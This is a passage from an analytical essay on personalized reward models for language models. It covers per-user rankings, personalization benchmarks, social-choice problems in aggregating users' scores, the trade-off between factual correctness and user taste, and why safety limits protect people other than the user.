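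But the same votes gave an average correlation of 0.43 when the researchers used Elo, a rating system from chess that starts every model at the same rating and adjusts two models' ratings after each contest between them. This is probably because users' votes tended to favour the same models as everyone else's. The researchers suggest instead that the Bradley–Terry rankings capture individual preferences more sensitively, and that Elo smooths the differences away towards the aggregate. Elo could not have done this, because each user's ratings started out equal and changed only with that user's own votes.

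The Bradley–Terry figure probably reflects a shortage of data. If a model has won both of its only two contests, raising its estimated strength always improves the fit to those votes, however high the estimate already is. Two lucky wins can therefore put a mediocre model at the top of a user's ranking. Elo would raise the model's rating by only a few dozen points for the same two wins.

Chance weakens the Elo correlation as well. When one of two rankings is noisy, the correlation to expect is roughly

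observed correlation = true correlation × √reliability

where reliability is the share of the variation in the noisy ranking that is real. Suppose that the models' true win rates have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. The users averaged 59 queries each, which is about six contests per model, and with six contests luck alone gives a win rate a standard deviation of about 20 points. The reliability is then about 0.35, and a user whose tastes were exactly average would still show a correlation of only about 0.6. For a user with the minimum of 25 votes it would be about 0.4. So a figure of 0.43 leaves room for real differences between users but doesn't require large ones. Splitting each user's votes in half and comparing the two rankings would measure the reliability directly.

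Users also asked about different things. One concentrated on history and government, while another covered more than 20 topics. If one model is better at history and another at programming, a historian and a programmer will rank them differently even if they apply the same standard. Gârbacea and colleagues found that a user's topics and writing style helped predict that user's ranking of models. Compared with guessing the average ranking, the error was 35% lower when rankings were computed with Elo and 12% lower with Bradley–Terry. These gains may be overstated, because the researchers chose the design of their prediction models based on how well it performed on the same 18 users for whom they report results. To the extent that the gains are real, they suggest that some of the variation between rankings comes from what people use chatbots for.

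### Benchmarks that select for disagreement

A benchmark can't distinguish a good personalized reward model from an ordinary one using response pairs on which everyone agrees. Benchmark builders therefore keep the pairs on which users might differ, as in UltraFeedback-P, which uses simulated users.

Ryan and colleagues built PersonalRewardBench this way from Chatbot Arena and PRISM. They first dropped users with fewer than five preference pairs. GPT-4o-mini then judged whether reasonable people could disagree about how to answer each query, which ruled out questions with a single correct answer, such as "What is 2+2?". Its judgments matched the researchers' own labels 83% of the time. Finally, five language models judged each remaining pair, and the researchers discarded the pair if all five agreed. Of the pairs left after the first step, the other two steps kept 1,338 of 10,092 from Chatbot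 Arena (13%) and 16,705 of 52,580 from PRISM (32%).

This is a sensible way to compare personalization methods. But the filters removed much of what people agree on, so an estimate based only on the remaining pairs would badly overstate how personal people's preferences are.

Users still agreed a good deal on the pairs that remained after filtering. Ordinary pooled reward models, fine-tuned on Arena and PRISM data, predicted 68–71% of users' choices on the filtered Arena pairs and 62–64% on the filtered PRISM pairs. Three earlier personalized methods, including VPL, reached at most 61% on Arena and 58% on PRISM. The comparison favored the pooled models, which could train on the unfiltered data and so had many more examples. But adding a written persona to the pooled models changed their accuracy by little more than a percentage point in either direction. One likely reason is that the last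 filter tested whether five language models disagreed with each other. They may disagree just because the two responses are about equally good, which doesn't mean that people with different tastes would choose differently.

### Equal quality, according to the ratings

*Personalized RewardBench* tries to hold general quality constant. Each of its 2,830 examples starts from a real user's question and a rubric listing the points that user wanted the answer to address. Gemini 3 Flash wrote one response that followed the rubric, labeled as chosen, and one that deliberately avoided it, labeled as rejected. According to the paper, the two are equally good in general and differ "exclusively" in how well they suit the user.

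Five annotators split the examples among themselves and rated each response from 1 to 5. The table shows the average rating for chosen responses, then the average for rejected ones.

| Domain | Factuality | Relevance | Helpfulness | Personal rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Art | 4.94 / 4.55 | 4.99 / 4.53 | 4.89 / 4.39 | 4.84 / 1.46 |
| Lifestyle | 4.96 / 4.66 | 4.97 / 4.63 | 4.95 / 4.55 | 4.88 / 1.44 |
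| Society | 4.99 / 4.72 | 4.98 / 4.50 | 4.97 / 4.30 | 4.93 / 1.49 |

The gap is by far the largest on the personal rubric, as the researchers intended. The rejected responses are close to the chosen ones in general quality, but they score 0.27 to 0.67 points lower on factuality, relevance and helpfulness in every domain. With at least 767 pairs in each domain, chance can't plausibly explain gaps of that size.

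The best models reached about 70–75% accuracy without any information about the user. Most of the others scored in the 60s, and two fell below 50% in at least one domain. The paper attributes the best models' accuracy to the overlap between personal and general needs. For example, one user's rubric includes communicating with a supervisor, which any sound advice about a problem at work would cover. The ratings suggest an additional explanation, which is that a reward model that scored only accuracy, relevance and helpfulness would tend to favour the chosen response anyway. Writing style probably matters less. Classifiers given only features such as function words, sentence length and punctuation could tell chosen from rejected responses 61–65% of the time, but rewording every response hardly changed the reward models' accuracy.

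When Gemini 3 Flash received the rubric, it picked the chosen response 98–99% of the time. The paper attributes the gap of more than 20 points between this and the other results to "genuinely personal preferences". But Gemini 3 Flash had written the responses to follow or avoid those rubrics, so its near-perfect score mainly confirms that the responses were written as intended. No user chose between the two responses. And with only one question per user, the benchmark can't show whether someone's rubric reflects a lasting taste or what they needed that day. If it reflects what they needed that day, the gap is due to missing context, and the chosen response would always be better by the single standard of how well it answers the person's question.

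The lower helpfulness ratings fit that interpretation. Annotators could see each user's rubric while they judged helpfulness, and an answer that leaves out what the user wanted to know is less helpful to that user. An annotator could reasonably lower both ratings for the same omission.

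## What is lost without a single score for all users

A user-conditioned reward model can rank two responses for a particular user, but not for everyone at once. The developer therefore can't choose a default answer by picking the one with the highest score, or reject a label because most other people disagree with it. The developer also can't add up users' scores without knowing how one user's scores compare with another's. Testing the model is harder too, because the user is often the only person who can say whether a personal score is right. How much these losses matter depends partly on how well a single score for all users did the same jobs.

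### Adding up users' scores

Suppose Ana and Ben share a household assistant that has to give them both the same answer. Response A scores 4 points higher than response B for Ana and 1 point lower for Ben, so A's total score is 3 points higher.

But the size of a score difference depends both on how much more the user values one response and on how consistently the user chooses:

score difference for u = β(u) × D(u)

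Here D(u) is the true difference in value to user u, and β(u) is that user's consistency. Choices reveal only the product β(u)D(u). Ana chooses A 98% of the time, and Ben chooses B 73% of the time. Ana may care more, or she may label carefully, with β = 8 and D = 0.5, while Ben labels in a hurry, with β = 0.5 and D = −2. In the second case, the true differences add up to −1.5, and B is the better answer for the household. More labels would only make the estimates of the products more precise. Reliability models can estimate each annotator's consistency because they assume the same quality gap for everyone. A developer who drops that assumption can no longer separate β from D.

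Economists and philosophers call this the problem of interpersonal comparison. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* describes a result by Amartya Sen that applies when each person's welfare is measurable but there is no common scale for comparing different people's welfare. With three or more options, no rule for ranking them can satisfy five modest conditions. These include that no single person dictates the ranking and that the ranking of two options depends only on people's welfare under those two. If people's gains and losses share a common unit, adding up welfare satisfies all five.

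Poddar and colleagues ran into the problem when they used variational preference learning to train one agent for many users. The mismatched scales of different users' scores made training harder and hid where users disagreed. The researchers therefore replaced each score with the response's average chance of winning:

s(A, u) = average over other responses B of P(A preferred to B by user u)

Every score then lies between 0 and 1. In a simulated maze where users preferred different goals, agents trained on these scores succeeded more often than agents trained on raw scores or on two simpler rescalings.

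Rescaling works as a training technique, but using it to compare users assumes that winning a comparison is worth the same to everyone. If A and B are the only responses, A's rescaled score is 0.96 higher than B's for Ana and 0.46 lower for Ben. The total still favours A, even if the true values favour B. Rescaling limits how much any one user can count, but Ben still counts for less because he is less consistent.

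Another option is to set each user's least preferred response to 0 and their favourite to 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that tying welfare to people's most and least preferred options may make comparisons between people possible, but creates problems with expensive tastes and adaptive preferences. An example of the latter is a user who has learned to expect very little and would count as fully satisfied on getting it.

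The best reply is that most personalized assistants never need to compare how strongly different users prefer an answer. If Ana and Ben each get their own answer, the model only has to compare A with B separately for each of them. A score pooled across users would not have shown whether Ana or Ben cared more either.

### One answer for everybody

Even a personalized product involves some decisions that apply to everyone, such as how to answer a stranger or which version of a model to release. The developer then needs a rule for turning many users' scores into one verdict. Suppose for now that the scores of two groups are comparable:

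| Response | Majority (80%) | Minority (20%) | Average | Worst-off group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 2 | 7.6 | 2 |
| B | 6 | 6 | 6.0 | 6 |

Averaging picks A. A rule that looks only at the worst-off group picks B.

*The Sign Estimator* (2025) justifies adding up users' utilities with a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. The theorem assumes that each user and society as a whole have coherent preferences between gambles, that society's preferences treat users alike, and that society is indifferent between two gambles whenever every user is. Under these assumptions, society must rank options by the sum of users' utilities. The theorem doesn't provide a way to measure those utilities on a common scale.

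*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) uses the worst-off-group rule instead. To sort annotators into groups, it assigns each annotator to whichever of several reward models best predicts their choices, retrains each model on its own annotators, and repeats. It then trains a single language model. At each step, it finds the group with the lowest average reward and adjusts the language model to raise that group's reward, with the usual penalty for moving too far from the original model.

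In a small test with film reviews, 80% of the simulated annotators wanted positive text and 20% wanted short text. Ordinary pooled training produced positive but long text, while MaxMin-RLHF produced text that was both positive and short. This was an easy case because a single review can satisfy both preferences.

A larger test used GPT-4 to simulate two groups of users with different preferences. When the groups were the same size, a pooled reward model predicted 67% of the first group's choices and 70% of the second's. When the first group was ten times larger, the figures were 72% and 42%. Chakraborty and colleagues report that overall accuracy fell from 69% to 57%, but those averages give the two groups equal weight. Weighted by group size, accuracy would have stayed at 69%, so a developer who looked only at the average across users would have missed the drop for the smaller group.

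GPT-4 then judged the trained language models against the untrained original. The MaxMin model won 57.5% of comparisons by the first group's standards and 60% by the second's. A model trained on the pooled reward from the ten-to-one data won 55% and 45%, respectively. The test used only 50 prompts, but the smaller group did worse under pooled training in all three datasets.

The worst-off-group rule needs more information than averaging does. Adding 5 to both of the minority's scores in the table makes them 7 and 11 but changes no predicted choice, because the Bradley–Terry formula uses only differences between scores. The lowest score is now 7 for A and 6 for B, so the rule switches to A, while averaging still favours A by the same 1.6 points. MaxMin-RLHF's algorithm compares the groups' learned rewards directly, so an arbitrary constant can determine which group it treats as worst off.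 *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) shows that a weighted average is the only way of combining rewards that leads to the same best language model no matter which rewards a developer learns, provided they fit the same choices.

Averaging gives the minority too little weight if they choose less consistently than the majority, because their scores then understate how much they care. Multiplying their original scores by four to correct for this would make the averages 8.8 for A and 9.6 for B, so averaging would pick B.

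The worst-off-group rule can be hard to defend even when scores are perfectly comparable. If 99% of users score A at 9 and B at 4, and the other 1% score A at 2 and B at 3, the rule picks B because its lowest score is 3 and A's is 2. The developer has to decide whether that is fair, because it can't be determined from users' choices between responses.

### The rule inside a pooled score

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that a pooled reward model combines annotators' preferences by a voting rule called the Borda count, even if nobody chooses a rule. In an election, the Borda count gives each option points according to its place in each voter's ranking. For a reward model, a response's Borda count is the average probability that a randomly chosen annotator prefers it to another response. The pooled scores rank responses in exactly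 the order of their Borda counts if the training pairs are a uniformly random sample, the data are unlimited and the model is flexible enough.

One example is a college-admissions chatbot whose users mostly come from high-income families. Some responses mention the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Suppose mentioning it lowers a response's value by 1 unit for each high-income user and raises it by 10 for each low-income user. If 80% of users have high incomes, mentioning the grant raises the average value by 1.2 units. But 80% of users choose the response without it, so a reward model trained on all users' pooled choices scores that response higher.

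Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that the Borda count equals the average, across users, of the percentile at which each user ranks a response among all the responses. So a pooled score does compare users, by treating a rise from the 40th to the 50th percentile as worth the same to everyone, however strongly each of them feels about it. Mentioning a grant that decides whether one user can afford college counts for no more than making another user's answer slightly tidier, if both changes raise the response by the same number of percentile points.

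For a single user, Poddar and colleagues' rescaled score for a response is almost the same as its win rate against other responses. Averaging these scores across users gives the response's win rate in the whole population, which is its Borda count. A developer could therefore build an accurate user-conditioned model, rescale its scores this way, average them and end up with the same ranking as a pooled model.

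The Borda count also makes the order of two responses depend on the others in the comparison. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 15 voters rank four options, and z beats x by 52 points to 51. One voter, who already prefers x to z, then moves x from second place to first and z from third to last. Now x wins by 52 to 51, although nobody has changed their mind about which of the two is better. That voter might have misreported their ranking to stop z from winning. Annotators for a pooled model have the same incentive to misreport, while a user whose choices affect only their own responses does not.

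How a developer collects labels can also change how RLHF combines annotators' preferences. According to *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026), when only one annotator labels each pair, RLHF follows the majority's preference between any two responses instead of the Borda count.

If a pooled score measured quality, the relative quality of two answers would depend on which other answers were in the dataset and on how many annotators saw each pair. That is hard to believe, so where users differ, personalization may not lose a measure of quality at all. The argument is weaker where they don't differ, because Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that pooled scores rank responses by average utility if individual deviations from the average are random and follow the same distribution for every response. Someone who thinks pooled scores measure quality could say that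 this condition describes careful annotators judging the same thing and occasionally making mistakes.

User-conditioned data may even allow a better verdict for everyone. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, studied how far a method's choice of response can fall short of the best average utility. They assumed that each user's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that all users are equally consistent, with the same β. If each user makes only one comparison, then for every method there are populations in which the best achievable average is larger than the method's own by a factor of at least

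(β / 2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

For β = 5, the factor is about 2.5, so the method gets only 40% of what is possible. For large β, pooled RLHF's worst case is at least about twice as bad. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) shows that for some populations, every RLHF algorithm can do arbitrarily badly at finding the average reward.

These limits come from not knowing enough about each person. Gölz and colleagues point out that many repeated comparisons by the same user would reveal that user's utilities, up to a constant. A user-conditioned model can use such data because it keeps track of who made each choice, which a pooled model discards. But averaging personal scores still requires assuming that everyone is equally consistent, which was the difficulty with Ana and Ben.

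A developer who doesn't know who the annotators are can at least look for signs of disagreement. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained a model to predict a range of scores for each response instead of one number. They tested it on data in which some annotators had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, without telling the model which was which. When they compared responses by average predicted score, one version ranked a harmful response above a safe one on 32% of prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. Using the low end of the range instead reduced this to 13%, with no loss of accuracy on helpfulness. This method resembles the worst-off-group rule but doesn't require sorting people into groups.

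### Mistakes by a user's own standard

With a single score for all users, a label that conflicts with the score may be an error. When each user sets their own standard, a label can be wrong only if it doesn't match what that user prefers, for example because they clicked the wrong button.

Poddar and colleagues simulated mistakes in users' choices by reversing some of the choices that their model used to identify each user. The model still predicted preferences better than a pooled model when a quarter of the choices were reversed. With half of them reversed, the choices contained no information about the user, and the model did no better than a pooled one. More choices per user made it more robust. For example, if there were two types of user and each choice pointed to the right type 75% of the time, a model that went by the majority and guessed in a tie would identify the type correctly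 75% of the time from two choices and 93% from eight.

Those researchers knew which labels were wrong because they had reversed them. When a real user makes a choice that doesn't fit their others, it may be a mistake or an exception they would stand by, so a developer can only ask again.

Personalized systems can also be wrong about who the user is. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, a language model made claims about people based on their chatbot conversations, and annotators checked whether the conversations supported those claims. Of the doubtful claims, 54% were overgeneralizations, such as the claim that someone was learning French because they had once asked for a translation. Another 16% confused the task with the person, as when the model took five years of marketing experience from a fictional cover letter and attributed it to the user. The researchers trained a small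 classifier to flag unsupported claims and had the language model revise them. In a test on 250 claims, the share that people accepted rose from 58% to more than 90%. Finding these mistakes required evidence about the user but no common standard for good responses.

A purely personal standard can't support the claim that Ben's careful, informed and settled choice is still the worse one. This matters little for the tone of a greeting. It matters much more if Ben has settled on a false date, because further evidence about his preferences would never show that the date is wrong.

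### Checking the model from outside

A developer can test a pooled reward model on the choices of people who had no part in its training, but other people's opinions are weaker evidence about a personalized model. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* asked three annotators to compare personalized responses with generic ones, and they rated 54.6% of the personalized responses no better. Language models used as judges gave higher ratings. But the annotators weren't the people the responses were written for, and those people might have liked them.

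The usual alternative is to see how well the model predicts choices by the same user that it hasn't seen. Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, tested whether success at this leads to better writing. Training a separate language model for every user is too expensive, so they used a personal reward model to steer a shared one. As the language model writes, it considers several possible next tokens (words or parts of words) and picks the one with the highest total of

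log probability of the token + λ × reward

where λ controls how strongly the reward steers the text.

The Pref-LaMP benchmark is built from researchers' abstracts and the titles they gave them. The language model writes a title for an abstract, and a measure called ROUGE-1 compares its words with those of the researcher's own title. The table gives results for a language model with three billion parameters. LoRE is a personalized reward model that mixes shared reward functions in different proportions for each user.

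| Method | Choices predicted correctly | Word overlap with the author's title |
|---|---|---|
| No reward model | – | 44.86 |
| Pooled reward model | 85.0% | 45.14 |
| LoRE | 65.6% | 45.14 |
| Random examples of the author's choices in the prompt | – | 45.63 |
| Relevant examples of the author's choices in the prompt | – | 46.82 |

The pooled model was almost 20 percentage points more accurate than LoRE at predicting choices, yet the titles produced with the two models were equally close to the authors' own. Rezk and colleagues conclude that accuracy at predicting choices is a poor guide to which reward model to use.

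The matching scores may reflect the steering method more than the reward models. The two models' results were within 0.03 points of each other for all four sizes of language model, which suggests that their rewards led to nearly the same titles. Even a perfect reward model would look useless if it hardly affected the steering. But another pooled model, with 84.7% accuracy, lowered the overlap to 36.4, so steering can change the text substantially, and high accuracy doesn't guarantee an improvement. Rezk and colleagues acknowledge that steering depends on splitting the reward for a whole response among its tokens, which is a known source of error. Their finding may not apply to language models fine-tuned on personal rewards.

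The study also shows the danger of using a reward model to evaluate outputs it has steered. The pooled model scored its steered titles above the unsteered ones 99.9% of the time, although their overlap with the authors' titles was only 0.28 points higher. LoRE scored its steered titles higher 73.8% of the time.

Comparing a generated title with one the user wrote is an outside check that doesn't require a standard shared by all users. It is imperfect, because an author might prefer the language model's title to their own. It also works only where users have already written the kind of text they are asking for, and many people turn to a chatbot because they haven't. Blind comparisons like those in PRISM-X suit a much wider range of requests, but each user has to judge their own model's responses, and a good result for one user doesn't show that the model works for another.

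## Questions with one correct answer for every user

A developer can check an answer to 7 × 8 without asking the user's opinion. For other questions, such as what to name a cat, the only thing to check is whether the user likes the answer. Most requests fall somewhere in between.

### Four kinds of question

| Kind of question | Example | What settles the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer for everyone | What 7 × 8 is, or whether a program passes its tests | The question alone |
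| Answer depends on circumstances | A safe dose of a drug, or the deadline for a legal appeal | The question and facts about the person, such as weight or country |
| Several acceptable answers | A dinner for a guest with a nut allergy | Limits rule out some answers, and taste chooses among the rest |
| Taste only | A name for a cat | What the user likes |

Whether a program passes its tests doesn't depend on the user, though users may prefer different styles among the many programs that pass. The safe dose of a drug does depend on who is taking it, so a model that ignores the user will get the dose wrong for some people. Conditioning on the user can therefore make a response more correct, not just better liked.

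One way to tell a user's circumstances from their taste is to ask whether the right answer would change if the user wanted something different and everything else stayed the same. A patient who wants a larger dose still can't safely take one, but someone who stops liking the name Felix should get a different suggestion. A user latent inferred from past choices mixes circumstances and taste, because those choices reflect both. A developer reading a written profile can at least see whether it contains "takes blood thinners" or "likes bold advice".

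It can be hard to tell whether a question has one correct answer. A question may seem to have conflicting answers until somebody supplies a missing circumstance, as with the two dates for Malaysia's independence. Experts may also disagree about whether a diet works, and there may be one answer that nobody knows yet. A common standard still applies, because presenting either view as settled is wrong for every user. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) likewise label contested, value-based and unverifiable claims separately from false ones when they test chatbots for sycophancy.

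A single request can also contain several kinds of question. A plan for a weekend in Rome includes opening hours, visa rules that depend on nationality, and a choice of museums. Classifying the parts of a response therefore makes more sense than classifying whole prompts, but a reward model gives the entire response one score.

### What a response says and how it says it

Even when a question has one correct answer, users can differ in how they want it worded. *PrefDisco* (2025), a benchmark for personalized reasoning, grades correctness and fit to the user's preferences separately. Two people who ask the same medical question may need the same answer, but one may want it given with reassurance and the other in precise terminology.

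Suppose Tom asks when the Berlin Wall fell. Response A is "1989." Response B thanks him warmly for the question but gives the year as 1991. Tom's weight on warmth is 1.5, as before, and his weight on correctness is 1. If A earns only the correctness weight and B earns only the warmth weight, A scores 1 and B scores 1.5, so the Bradley–Terry formula predicts that he will choose the wrong answer 62% of the time.

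The correct year is the same for every user, and only the preferred warmth varies. A response with the right year and B's warmth would score 2.5, higher than A or B, so Tom can have both accuracy and the tone he likes. A language model in training can write that response if it has learned the year. If it hasn't, adding warmth is an easier way to raise its score. If A and B were the only responses available, A should score higher, because Tom asked for a date and B doesn't give the right one.

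Some existing scoring rules don't reliably rank A first. Okite, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking and Improving LLM Robustness for Personalized Generation*, count a response as successful only if it is correct and follows the user's preference. A doesn't follow the preference and B is incorrect, so both fail. A grading rubric in *Towards Faithful and Controllable Personalization via Critique-Post-Edit Reinforcement Learning* (2025) deducts 3 to 4 points for a factual error and separately awards up to 5 points for personalization. If a developer simply added the two parts, B could lose 4 points for getting the year wrong, gain 4 for suiting Tom, and still beat A by a point if A lost 1 for using nothing the system knew about him.

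The line between content and wording isn't always obvious. Shortening "Take two tablets, but no more than eight a day" to "Take two tablets" removes the daily limit. A confident tone can mislead as effectively as a false statement. Two responses differ only in wording if a reader would believe the same things after reading either one.

When readers rate a response as factual, their rating may partly reflect its length rather than its accuracy. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed ratings by 1,396 PRISM participants, who tended to perceive longer responses as more "factual and informative". The density of numbers and names made almost no difference.

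Okite and colleagues tried to separate content from wording by using two language models. The first answers the question without seeing the user's preferences, and the second adapts the answer to them. On questions that the model could answer correctly without any preferences, the share of responses that were incorrect or did not fit the user's preferences fell from 9.0% to 6.5% for a Llama model with 70 billion parameters and from 26.1% to 18.9% for Mixtral. The design suits their test questions, which have the same answer for everyone. To recommend a drug dose, the first model would need to know the patient's weight, so the developer would have to give it personal circumstances but not tastes.

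### Honesty as a type of user

In UltraFeedback-P, one artificial user always chooses the more helpful response, and another always chooses the more honest one. If real users gave higher scores to more helpful responses even when they were less honest, should a model treat that as a matter of taste and cater to it?

Whether a question has one correct answer for every user depends on what the attributes mean. *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023), which describes the original dataset, defines honesty as a model knowing what it doesn't know and expressing its uncertainty. Agreement with real-world facts is a separate attribute, truthfulness. Helpfulness already includes giving correct answers, so a user who prefers helpfulness to honesty isn't asking for lies. A disputed pair might consist of a full, confident answer and a less complete one that expresses uncertainty. GPT-4 scored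 the responses, so no person chose to give up honesty for helpfulness.

There is a good case for serving a preference for fewer caveats, since caveats take up space and attention. Someone looking for ideas for a talk may prefer ten bold suggestions to four careful ones, and an expert who knows where the doubts lie gains little from reading them again. A user who asks for a best guess with no caveats knows that the answer is a guess, so leaving the caveats out does not deceive them.

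The argument against letting users waive accurate confidence is that they can waive only what they know about. If a response states a guess as a fact, a user may choose it because they mistake the guess for knowledge, and a model that learns from that choice will produce more guesses stated as facts. Whether the evidence justifies 90% confidence doesn't depend on who is asking, just as the year the Berlin Wall fell doesn't.

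A model can reasonably learn how much space a user wants it to give to doubts, but it shouldn't learn to overstate its confidence for users who like confident answers. UltraFeedback-P can't teach a reward model this distinction, because its single honesty score covers both how much a response discusses doubts and whether it overstates its confidence. A developer could instead use pairs of responses that convey the same confidence, where one explains more of the reasons for doubt. If a user consistently preferred one kind, that would be much better evidence of taste.

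Real users don't seem to divide neatly into these types. PRISM participants called both factuality and helpfulness very important, but they didn't have to choose between them, so their answers don't show which they would give up. The ratings of actual responses that Chen and colleagues analysed are more informative. An increase of one standard deviation in refusals and "as an AI" disclaimers went with a rating 2.1 points lower, while the same increase in caution and caveat phrases went with practically no change. Some participants may still like caveats and others hate them, since opposite preferences could cancel out in the average.

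### The personalization tax

Training on one user's choices can also damage abilities the user never asked to change. Dong and colleagues started with a reward model that was good at judging safety and reasoning. They fine-tuned a separate copy for each user and tested the copies on RewardBench, a general benchmark for reward models. On P-SOUPS and PersonalLLM, the two datasets with simulated users, the copies became much better at predicting their users' choices, but their safety and reasoning scores fell by up to 20%. The researchers call this loss a *personalization tax*. On TL;DR, the dataset with human annotators, the scores stayed largely stable.

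The loss could mean that what users want conflicts with safety and sound reasoning. It could also be forgetting, in which fine-tuning on new data overwrites abilities the new data don't exercise.

Conflict probably doesn't explain the P-SOUPS results. Its users differ only in the expertise, informativeness and style they want, and a user can prefer a friendly style without preferring bad reasoning or dangerous advice. PersonalLLM is less clear because its simulated users are themselves reward models. If one of them scores reasoning badly, a model trained to imitate it should become worse at reasoning. That conflict would be real, but it would come from the simulated user's faults and not from what a person wants.

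The stable result on TL;DR is compatible with forgetting. Summaries of Reddit posts don't exercise safety or mathematical reasoning either, but fine-tuning on them probably changed the model very little, since accuracy at predicting the annotators' choices also stayed largely stable. The model therefore had little opportunity to forget anything. Together, the three datasets fit forgetting better than conflict, though they don't prove it.

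A developer could test this by mixing general safety and reasoning pairs into each user's training data. If the benchmark scores recovered and the model still predicted the user's choices equally well, forgetting would explain the drop. If every gain in safety made the model worse at predicting the user, the user's preferences would really conflict with safety. The first outcome seems much more likely for P-SOUPS. A developer could fix forgetting without overriding anyone's taste, but in either case users would get the damaged model until somebody checked.

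### When a user's history changes the facts

Other researchers have tested language models with information about the user in their prompts. These experiments do not use personalized reward models, so they can show whether such information makes factual answers less accurate, but not whether a personalized reward model gives wrong answers high scores. A reward model that takes a written persona as input might have similar problems, but that would need its own test.

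Okite and colleagues took multiple-choice questions with known answers and added a relevant preference, such as a liking for practical examples. They then counted how often a model missed a question it had answered correctly without the preference. This happened on 5% of such questions for GPT-4.1 and the strongest Llama model, and on 26% for Mistral-7B. On harder questions, a preference for concise answers could make the model skip reasoning steps it needed.

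The 5% figure overstates the net loss, because other answers changed from wrong to right. The researchers also report that, for GPT-4.1 and the strongest Llama, more than 8% of the questions a model got right in at least one condition, with or without a preference, were right in only one. For every 100 questions that the model answered correctly without a preference, 95 stayed correct with one, so at least 95/0.92, or about 103, were correct in at least one condition. At least 3 answers therefore became correct while 5 became wrong, a net loss of at most 2. Much of the change may come from the instability that any alteration to a prompt can cause.

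*When Personalization Misleads* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) studies errors that appear only when a model has a user's chat history. Its benchmark, PFQABench, combines the histories of 500 users with 1,000 questions. Half of the questions require the history, and the other half are general factual questions that the history can't help answer. Across three models and four ways of supplying the history, accuracy on the factual questions was only 9–40%.

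Their repair changes the model's internal activations while it writes. A small classifier estimates from those activations whether the history is likely to distort a factual answer. The hard version removes the history's effect on the activations when the estimated risk is high. The soft version only pushes the activations towards the pattern typical of factual answers or of personal ones. The mixed version works like the hard version when the risk is high and like the soft version when it is low. The table gives results for an eight-billion-parameter Llama model that retrieves relevant parts of the history.

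| Version | Factual questions correct | Personal questions correct |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 8.8% | 35.6% |
| Soft | 31.2% | 36.0% |
| Hard | 80.8% | 25.6% |
| Mixed | 80.4% | 34.8% |

The mixed repair recovered most of the factual answers and barely worsened the personal ones. But the starting figure of 8.8% is weak evidence about ordinary use, because the researchers deliberately chose factual questions that resembled each user's past conversations, and the prompt told the model to answer from the chat history. A model that followed this instruction and replied that the history didn't contain the answer would have been marked wrong.

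The two halves of the benchmark also come from different sources, so the classifier may have learned mainly to recognize trivia questions. Recognizing trivia would still be useful for deciding when to ignore a user's history, but it wouldn't help with a question about a drug dose, where the correct answer depends on the medicines the user mentioned last week.

Sun and colleagues also had small language models play pupils who learned facts from larger ones. Pupils whose teachers had a user's chat history were 10.5% less accurate on average. However, the ordinary teachers were told to explain in detail, step by step, as if to a beginner, while the personalized teachers were told to answer concisely from the chat history. The difference in accuracy could therefore come from the teaching style as much as from the history.

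More recent models lost much less accuracy when Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested them for *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*. Their set of tests, PRISK, includes questions from standard tests of arithmetic, common sense and academic knowledge, reworded to sound conversational. They tested 13 models with no information about the user, with a profile, with retrieved conversations, and with both. Adding a profile lowered accuracy by at most 4.3% in the three models for which they report the change.

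The paper's headline figure for irrelevant personalization, an average degradation of 45.9%, is based on a language model's judgment of whether each response brought in personal details that the question didn't need, not whether the answer was correct. An arithmetic answer that mentions the user's divorce is clumsy and perhaps intrusive, but it can still be correct. Claude Haiku 4.5's score on this measure rose from 15.6 to 91.0 out of 100 when it was asked to consider first whether it needed the personal information, so much of the problem is easy to suppress.

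On questions with several acceptable answers, the problem was instead that models left out useful suggestions when they had a user's profile. Wang and colleagues gave models 100 requests for advice from each of 50 invented people and marked which suggestions would be useful to each person. GPT-5.4 mentioned 87.4% of the useful suggestions without a profile and 34.2% with one. Which useful suggestions were missing varied with attributes such as gender and age, which looks more like stereotyping than adapting to users' tastes, though a shorter list may suit some users. Asking models to reflect first helped much less here, raising GPT-5.4-mini's share from 39.1% to 45.4% when it had both a profile and past conversations.

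### Safety limits protect other people

A dangerous answer can be correct, and instructions for making a nerve agent are harmful because they work. Unlike Tom, who receives the wrong year for the Berlin Wall, someone who receives these instructions gets what they asked for. The reason to withhold them is that the nerve agent might kill people, not that they fail as an answer.

The training data records only the choices of people who read the responses, so it leaves out other people the responses affect. A descriptive score could accurately reflect someone's preference for full instructions over a refusal, but a developer would still have no reason to act on it.

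PRISM participants disagreed more about the importance of safe responses than about the importance of factual ones, with standard deviations of 25 and 16 points. This disagreement is weak evidence that safety is a matter of taste, because a person who cares little about safety may not be the one who bears the risk.

Poddar and colleagues suggest that variational preference learning could make models safer by letting them refuse to answer when the user's preferences remain uncertain. This might help against attacks that exploit conflicting rewards. It wouldn't stop a user whose choices all clearly favour dangerous answers, since there would be little uncertainty about that user's preferences.

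Circumstances can affect safety limits too. A toxicologist may have good reason to ask about lethal doses, but a poisoner can claim to be a toxicologist. A model that believes the poisoner can harm someone other than the user, unlike one that misjudges the weight of a patient asking about their own dose. A developer should therefore require better evidence about the user before relaxing a safety limit than before choosing a technical explanation.

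The same difference matters for the personalization tax. A poet might be content with a model that can no longer judge algebra, but can't agree on other people's behalf to make them less safe. Risks that fall only on the user, such as climbing a dangerous route alone, are harder to judge because the user may be entitled to take them.

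## What a user prefers and what is good for that user

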